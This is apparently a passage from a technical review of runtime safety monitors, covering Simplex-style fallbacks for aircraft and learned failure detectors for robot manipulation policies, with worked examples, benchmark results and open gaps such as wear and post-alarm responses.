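Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gradual system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Their program simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. It then calculates how close the manoeuvre would come to a safety limit. As that margin shrinks, the program mixes more of the backup into the pilot's command, roughly according to

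command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

With ample room, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If the pilot commands a descent of 40 metres per second and the backup commands level flight, a λ of 0.75 results in a commanded descent of 10 metres per second.

The researchers ran 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and flight area. The aircraft stayed within all the limits, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is strong evidence that the method works on a fast, full-size aircraft. But the system supervised a person, not a learned controller, and the researchers did not test what happens when it loses the measurements it relies on.

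### The aviation standard

Aircraft developers traditionally show that software is safe through how they design and test it, which is difficult for a neural network. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), lets developers instead use runtime assurance to meet safety requirements for a complex function that they cannot assure by design. The previous edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft.

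The ASTM standard shifts the burden of proof to the parts that supervise the complex function, which must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets. Brakes and a speed sensor can probably meet a high level. The monitor in the taxiing simulation is harder to approve, because it is itself a neural network and its guarantee comes from only 100 trial runs.

Collins Aerospace applied the 2017 edition to a neural network that taxis an aircraft. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the demonstration used several different monitors and that the system stayed safe despite defects in the network. Collins Aerospace says the defect in its videos was simulated. The demonstration therefore shows that the monitors can catch a known defect, but not how often they would catch unknown ones.

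Developers can also look for such defects in advance. In slides on a Boeing collision-avoidance network, Cofer (2023) reports that a mathematical check found a case in which the network's aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to design checks and testing, to address the risks that remain after them.

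### What the guarantee leaves out

The recoverable set is only as accurate as the model of the vehicle. If a wet runway halves the braking deceleration to 0.5 metres per second per second, the aircraft needs 27.5 metres to stop instead of 15. With the same camera errors, an aircraft that seemed to be 2.9 metres from the centre line could end up 7.5 metres from it, beyond the edge of the runway, even if the monitor raised the alarm on time.

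*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this with a monitor that estimates how far the vehicle's behaviour departs from the model, much like the residual in a factory arm. If the difference becomes too large, the fallback takes over, even when the vehicle is far from any hazard. The fallback is also designed to tolerate differences up to a known limit. The paper's guarantee holds only if no sensor or actuator fails, so it does not cover a broken brake.

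Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone likewise assume that the speed measurement stays accurate. In practice, snow can block the camera's view and make the runway slippery at the same time, a common-cause failure that affects both the normal controller and its fallback. The aircraft could measure its braking at every routine stop and update the recoverable set. If the brakes had weakened, it would taxi more slowly or not start taxiing at all.

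A backup controller can also fail along with the main one if both run on the same computer. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran a neural controller and a safe controller on one chip, separated by software, and tested them on a rover and a balancing pendulum. The separation protects the safe controller if the neural network's part of the system crashes, is hacked or responds late, but it would not help if the chip lost power.

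Caution also reduces performance. If an engineer always assumes wet-runway braking, the fallback takes over at 27.5 metres even on dry days. Returning control too soon can make the system alternate between two controllers, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a machine unstable. A common remedy is to set separate thresholds, for example switching to the fallback at 15 metres and back only at 25. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to avoid unnecessary fallbacks by letting the learned and verified parts of a perception system exchange information.

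The taxiing aircraft cannot switch back, so a short rain shower would leave it stopped until someone intervened. About 600 of the test runs had no disturbance, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few in a thousand. At a rate of 0.5%, an airport with 400 such taxi runs a day would have two needless stops daily. The simulation counts a stopped aircraft as safe if it is on the runway, but at a working airport another aircraft may be about to land there. The recovery set would then have to be a taxiway or parking area, which is harder to reach without a camera.

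## Failure detectors for robots that learn from demonstrations

The taxiing aircraft uses a neural network only to estimate its position, and a conventional controller steers it. Many newer robots instead use a learned policy that turns camera images directly into movements. In imitation learning, people steer the robot through a task many times, and the policy learns to produce similar movements in similar situations. Such a robot can fail even when its cameras, motors and computers are all working, so a monitor that checks only for hardware faults can miss the failure.

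### Failing with nothing broken

A small error can move a robot arm outside the positions in its demonstrations. Its next movement is then less accurate, which takes it further outside. The policy may also continue as if a failed step had worked. In simulated runs shown in *SAFE* (2025), two policies missed the object they were supposed to grasp but still went on to the placing movement.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's next movements. Engineers usually start from a model trained on pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots performing many tasks. According to *SAFE*, such models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks from their training, but in only 30 to 60% of attempts at new tasks.

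The policy's own confidence is a poor indicator of these failures. Some models choose each movement from a list of options and assign a probability to every option, much like the kitchen robot's language model. *SAFE* tested four confidence measures based on these probabilities and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run looks riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%, and on new tasks the four measures averaged only 54 to 62%.

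### Comparing each plan with the next

A policy typically plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again from a new image. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, detect erratic behaviour by comparing consecutive plans where they overlap. If a robot plans 16 movements and carries out eight, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. In a successful run, the two should roughly agree.

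Many of these policies include randomness, so two plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. Agia and colleagues therefore draw many plans at each step and compare the two groups. Suppose that half the plans pass an obstacle on the left, both before and after the robot moves. The groups agree, although individual plans differ. If the share passing on the left drops from 90% to 10%, the robot has changed its mind about the route, and the difference between the shares is 0.8. The actual method uses statistical distances that compare whole movements, and adds them up over the run:

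score = distance₁ + distance₂ + … + distanceₜ.

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a level that only 5% of successful calibration runs reached. For each simulated task, Agia and colleagues used 50 successful runs and no failed ones for calibration. In one task, two mobile robots had to close a box, sometimes one of an unfamiliar size. The detector caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs.

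The detector does much worse when the robot's plans stay consistent as it fails, for example when it stands still or puts an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the detector caught only 44% of all failures.

### Judging progress from video

To catch smooth failures, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model. It receives a description of the task, images from the run so far, the time elapsed and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is still making enough progress. They call the combination Sentinel. In the tests where comparing plans had caught 44% of failures, Sentinel caught 93%, but its false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher.

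The model needs video, which shows how the scene has changed, to tell failures from successes. In the box task, GPT-4o classified every run as a failure when given a single image. With video, it caught 77% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successes. It took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which may be fast enough for a stalled robot but not for one about to knock over a glass. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may be faster and more accurate.

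Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that pushed a chair to a target position. They calibrated the plan comparison on ten successful runs, then tested both parts on ten more successful runs and ten failed ones.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
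| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

The result is encouraging, but one false alarm in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

### Unfamiliar images and uncertain movements

Other detectors check whether the robot's surroundings resemble those in successful runs. Used alone, they cause many false alarms, because a policy can often handle something new. In the box task, three such detectors flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box.

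Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore raise an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's movements are uncertain at the same time. Their method, FIPER, measures unfamiliarity with two small neural networks. One has random, fixed settings. The other learns to reproduce its output, but only for observations from successful runs. The score is

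unfamiliarity = distance between the two networks' outputs.

The distance between the two networks' outputs is small for familiar observations, because the trained network has learned what the fixed one produces for them. It grows when the robot encounters a new kind of observation, for which the trained network hasn't learned the fixed one's output.

For uncertainty, FIPER draws a batch of plans, divides the range of possible movements into bins and calculates the entropy:

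entropy = −Σ (share of plans in a bin × ln of that share).

Suppose five of ten plans move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left and five move it 10 centimetres to the right. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the ten plans instead fall into ten neighbouring bins, each a centimetre wide, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.3. The standard deviation ranks the cases in the opposite order, at 10 centimetres for the two clear options and about 3 centimetres for the scattered plans. Entropy is the better measure here because a robot with two good routes isn't necessarily failing.

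Römer and colleagues trained and calibrated the detector on 50 successful runs of each of three simulated tasks and ten of each of two real ones. The real tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They then changed the objects' sizes, shapes or starting positions to cause failures. The table gives averages over all five tasks, with alarm times as a share of the longest permitted run.

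| Rule for the alarm | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, constant thresholds | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but a 35% rate is still far too high for a robot that is supposed to work alone. The stricter thresholds were meant to limit false alarms to 1–10% of successful runs. The rate was higher in the test, probably because many of the successes were in changed scenes that the calibration runs did not cover. Results also varied by task. Balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, was 96% for the chair but 66% for sorting blocks.

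FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, also works without failure examples. As Römer and colleagues describe its score, a model learns to turn random noise into the image features found in successful runs. For a new image, the program runs this model backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. The score is the squared length of that noise:

score = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ².

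If the noise consists of 100 standard random numbers, the score is usually near 100 and rarely above 140. A score of 200 would therefore mark the image as unfamiliar. In Römer and colleagues' tests, this score averaged 69% balanced accuracy, compared with 78% for FIPER. Its accuracy was 92% on the chair task but 55%, close to guessing, on pushing a T-shaped block.

Results like these depend on who runs the tests. Agia and colleagues' plan comparison had a balanced accuracy of over 90% on the T-shaped block in their own tests, but 71% in tests by Römer and colleagues. Different thresholds may explain part of the gap.

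### Learning from failed runs

A detector can also learn what failure looks like from examples. *SAFE* describes a small classifier that uses the numbers in the last layer of a vision-language-action model. The researchers found that these numbers fell into a similar region when the model was failing, even across different tasks. The simpler version of the classifier turns them into a value between 0 and 1 at each step and adds up the values:

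score = value₁ + value₂ + … + valueₜ.

Training raises this total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. A person only has to label each run as a success or failure, without marking when it went wrong. The other version uses a network with a memory of earlier steps.

In simulation, the researchers trained the classifier on some tasks and held out others. The simpler version averaged an AUROC of 81% on the training tasks and 78% on the held-out ones, and took less than a millisecond per step. Some competing methods require drawing ten plans instead of one, which made two of the robot policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

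The researchers also tested a real Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each, and held out three tasks at a time. The simpler version was again the most accurate of the methods compared. In simulation, the classifier sometimes raised an alarm before the moment a person had marked as the failure. In two examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

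Collecting failures gets harder as policies improve. A robot that fails in half its attempts needs about 60 runs to produce 30 failures, while one that fails once in 100 attempts needs about 3,000. The researchers left one simulated task, picking up a drinks can, out of their tests because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. Failures can be staged with toy blocks, but staging them is riskier with glassware or people nearby. Detectors that need only successful runs avoid this problem, though they have more trouble telling a new situation from a dangerous one.

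The real arm failed in half of its test runs. On a robot that seldom fails, a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

### Turning scores into an alarm

All these methods produce a new score every fraction of a second. An alarm based on a single high score would react to every brief hesitation. In tests by Römer and colleagues, judging each moment by itself produced false alarms in most successful runs.

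A cumulative-sum alarm, a method from industrial quality control, responds to scores that stay high. At each step, it adds the new score to a running sum and subtracts a fixed allowance for normal variation. The sum can't fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score − allowance).

With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm limit of 1.2, five scores give the following result.

| Step | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Running sum |
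|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth step. Without the floor of zero, the sum would have started at −0.3 and reached only 1.0 by then. After 100 normal steps with a score of 0.2, the sum without a floor would be −30, and the robot could fail for a long time before the sum recovered. With the floor, a single score of 1.1 would raise the sum from zero to 0.6, and later scores of 0.2 would bring it back to zero without an alarm.

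*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) uses a version that records only whether each movement is unusual. If 5% of normal movements count as unusual, each unusual movement adds 0.95 to the sum and every other movement subtracts 0.05. The sum therefore tends to grow only when more than 5% of movements are unusual.

A plain total without an allowance has a different weakness in that it can raise an alarm only because a run is long. Suppose that every step scores 0.2, successful runs end after 100 steps, and the alarm limit is 25. A successful run ends with a total of 20, but a stuck robot with the same scores reaches the limit at step 125. Römer and colleagues found this effect when they compared totals over the whole run with totals over a short recent period. The whole-run total could be more accurate, but it detected failures much later. It also detected them mostly because failed runs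 last longer, so a simple timer could provide much of the same information.

The limit can also change during a run, since grasping an object usually produces higher scores than moving through empty space. Several of these detectors apply conformal prediction to successful runs to set a separate limit for each moment. The guarantee again holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs.

### Finding the moment a run goes wrong

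*SAFE* treats every step of a failed run as an example of failure, even when most of the run was fine, as when a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simple labels but trains the detector to find on its own the part of the run that went wrong.

Their training compares the most suspicious step of a failed run with the most suspicious step of a successful one, and applies a penalty of

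max(0, margin − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run).

Suppose the failed run has scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the successful run peaks at 0.4, and the margin is 0.5. The penalty is 0.1, so training pushes the two peaks slightly further apart. This penalty doesn't raise the low scores at the start of the failed run. Another penalty is based on the sharpest rise in the failed run, here from 0.2 to 0.8, and pushes the average score after the rise to be higher than the average before it.

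Park and colleagues compared their detector with earlier ones on three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. To make the comparison fairer, they gave FAIL-Detect's score access to failed runs as well. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, first on the detector's training tasks and then on new tasks.

| Policy and setting | FAIL-Detect's score | *SAFE*, simpler version | Hide-and-Seek |
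|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 66 / 55 | 82 / 78 | 85 / 83 |
| π0, simulation | 79 / 68 | 87 / 80 | 89 / 89 |
| π0.5, simulation | 62 / 67 | 79 / 64 | 86 / 71 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 70 / 66 | 99 / 80 | 97 / 91 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | 90 / 84 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 97 |

Hide-and-Seek was the best of the three on new tasks in every setting, including on the real arm. In a comparison with a vision-language model that watched the video, it had a balanced accuracy of 84%, against 71% for the model. It took 0.001 seconds per step, while the model took 2.3 seconds.

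These figures come from thresholds set to allow false alarms in 15 to 25% of successful runs. That is far above the limit of about 1% that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found for failures that only waste time. Even a robot that handles breakable objects would be hard to use if it stopped in one in five successful runs.

### Predicting the result of the next movement

A scene can look normal just before the robot makes a bad movement. For example, a gripper above a stack of plates may be about to lift the top plate or knock the stack over. *ReAP* therefore combines a detector that judges the current camera image with a predictor that estimates the risk after the movements the policy has just proposed. It raises an alarm if either one does.

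The detector is trained to output 0 throughout a successful run and a score that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed one. The predictor then learns how a series of movements will change the detector's internal description of the scene. It is fast because it doesn't have to generate a picture of the future. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to the policy's planning time.

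The predictor uses the proposed movements. Its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when the researchers replaced them with movements from another run of the same task. Across four simulated settings, the complete system averaged 80% balanced accuracy. It raised the alarm 41% of the way through a run on average, counting missed failures as alarms at the end of the run.

On a real robot, *ReAP* reports that its detector had a balanced accuracy of 80% for picking up cubes, compared with 68% for the classifier from *SAFE*. The advantage was much smaller for folding cloth (71% compared with 69%) and stacking plates (90% compared with 89%). The researchers trained the detector on runs of these same tasks, so this test doesn't show how it would handle new ones.

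### Watching only the motor commands

A policy's internal features may be unavailable, for example if a company buys it as a closed product. Gupta tested monitors that use only the movement commands. They take about 13 microseconds per step and need no training on failures, though they use demonstrations to set limits.

The most useful signal was how often the commands reversed direction. If a joint receives the commands +2, +3, −1, +2 and +1, the direction changes in two of four transitions, a reversal rate of 50%. A high rate suggests that the robot is going back and forth without making progress. Gupta compared the reversal rate with jerk, which measures how quickly acceleration changes, and with movements above a speed limit. The table shows how well each signal separated failed from successful runs, as AUROC in per cent.

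| Policy | Reversals | Jerk | Speed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT, which combines movements from a fixed set | 93 | 88 | 69 |
| ACT, which plans continuous movements in blocks | 91 | 69 | 52 |
| Diffusion Policy, which gradually refines random movements | 79 | 41 | 41 |

Jerk is a good failure signal for VQ-BeT because switching between movements in its set causes sudden jumps, especially when the policy is performing poorly. Diffusion Policy tends to fail without such jumps. A speed limit may still prevent a dangerous movement, but it is a poor indicator of whether the robot is completing its task.

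Part of the difference may come from the tasks. ACT controlled two simulated arms with 14 joints, while the other two policies pushed a block across a flat surface. Gupta did not test OpenVLA or π0, or any real robot. The scores cover whole runs, so they don't show how early a reversal monitor could give a warning.

### New scenes and changed cameras

A detector that works on a new task may still fail if the lighting, background or camera changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions, ran the policy again and used these runs to train and calibrate the classifier from *SAFE*. They then tested it on a real Franka arm with other changes, including new objects, new tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions.

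They report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of failures caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For π0 on the real arm, the extra runs raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, since about 58% of the runs failed and this strategy catches all of them. Such a detector would be useless, so F1 alone is a poor measure here, but 0.54 is still a weak result. It is an average over nine settings, and at the strictest, set to give false alarms in 10% of successful runs, F1 was 0.30. With another policy, π0-FAST, the average F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

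Extra training runs help most if they include changes similar to those the robot will later meet. In simulation, changing both the scene and the wording of the instructions worked better than changing only one. But using every kind of change the researchers had devised generally worked worse than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered the camera images. A black rectangle over part of the image reduced OpenVLA's success in simulation from 57 to 17 out of 100 runs. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed runs, it separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 97%. Measuring how much the planned movements varied when the image shifted slightly worked no better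 than guessing, with an AUROC of 50%.

The classifier had trained on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it would probably score lower than 97% on independent runs. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it, AUROC fell to 69%. Changing the colours caused no failures, so that test could not measure detection.

The classifier was also too sensitive. It issued an average of 3.3 warnings per run on unaltered images, even though the researchers had set its threshold using those same runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images. But averaging about three warnings per short task would risk the cry-wolf effect, in which people start to ignore alarms.

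Evidence that these detectors can catch failures on new tasks is now fairly good, including on real robot arms, although the best results come from a few tasks in one laboratory. Evidence that they still work when the camera changes is much weaker. A detector trained on one workstation should therefore have new calibration runs if somebody moves the camera or changes the lighting, even if the task stays the same.

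### What the robot does after an alarm

An accurate alarm helps only if the robot has a useful response, and most of these experiments did not test one. In the real-robot runs in *ReAP*, the researchers recorded the alarms but let the robot continue, so that they could compare every detector fairly on the same runs. The results therefore don't show whether stopping the robot would have prevented damage to a plate.

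Only Gupta's main results compare task success with and without an intervention. Park and colleagues, and Mahato and Ren, tested interventions only in side experiments. Gupta's program reduced any movement that exceeded its limits, whether or not the robot seemed to be failing. Success fell from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these drops was statistically significant, so the limits did not clearly reduce success.

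The best response probably depends on what caused the alarm. Pausing is sensible when successive plans conflict, because the next movement may be harmful. An arm on a table can usually pause safely, but a robot carrying something heavy may first need to put it down. Unlike the taxiing aircraft, none of these detectors plans a safe stop in advance. A pause alone may not solve the problem, because the policy will restart from almost the same image.

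Retrying makes sense after a missed grasp if the object is still within reach and undamaged. The robot first needs to move back to a position like those in its demonstrations, or it may repeat the error. This seems consistent with experiments by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, in which a scripted recovery movement rescued more runs than continuing did.

If the retry also fails, the robot can ask a person. That person can't tell from a single risk score what went wrong, but a vision-language model can add a description such as "the gripper closed beside the cup". The model takes a few seconds, which matters little once the robot has stopped. Such explanations need checking, because the models that Pathak and Krishna tested were often wrong about the cause of a failure.

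All three responses depend on the alarm coming early enough. If a task takes a minute and the alarm comes after 30% of that time, the robot has 42 seconds left. That is plenty of time to try again if the robot missed a cup, but the alarm is too late if the robot knocked the cup off the table at 15 seconds. Researchers could test directly whether alarms come in time to help by running the robot with the detector on and off, then comparing how many tasks succeed, how many objects break and how much time people spend helping.

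### Worn joints and faulty sensors

The main experiments in these eight papers changed objects, positions, instructions, lighting or camera images. None of them used a worn gearbox, a weak motor or a failing sensor. The black rectangle in Mahato and Ren's simulation comes closest, since it resembles dirt on a lens. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the detectors would respond as a robot ages.

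Some detectors might detect wear indirectly. If extra friction makes an arm lag behind its commands, the policy may keep correcting the arm's position, which could increase the number of reversals. FIPER might detect unfamiliar joint positions, because the policies it monitored received joint positions as well as images. But a policy that compensates well could finish the task with normal-looking movements and trigger no alarm, just as limping can mask damage to a legged robot's leg.

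Wear can also make the detector less accurate. If it was calibrated on a new arm, an older arm's slower movements might trigger false alarms or hide real failures. Researchers could test this by adding friction to one joint or delaying one camera's images, then measuring the detector's errors and the robot's success rate.

Until such tests exist, a learned detector should run alongside the ordinary hardware monitors. Using both would also help the robot choose its response. If the learned detector raises an alarm while the joint residuals are normal, another attempt may work. If a joint also shows much more friction than usual, the robot should stop and call a technician, because a new plan will not repair the joint.
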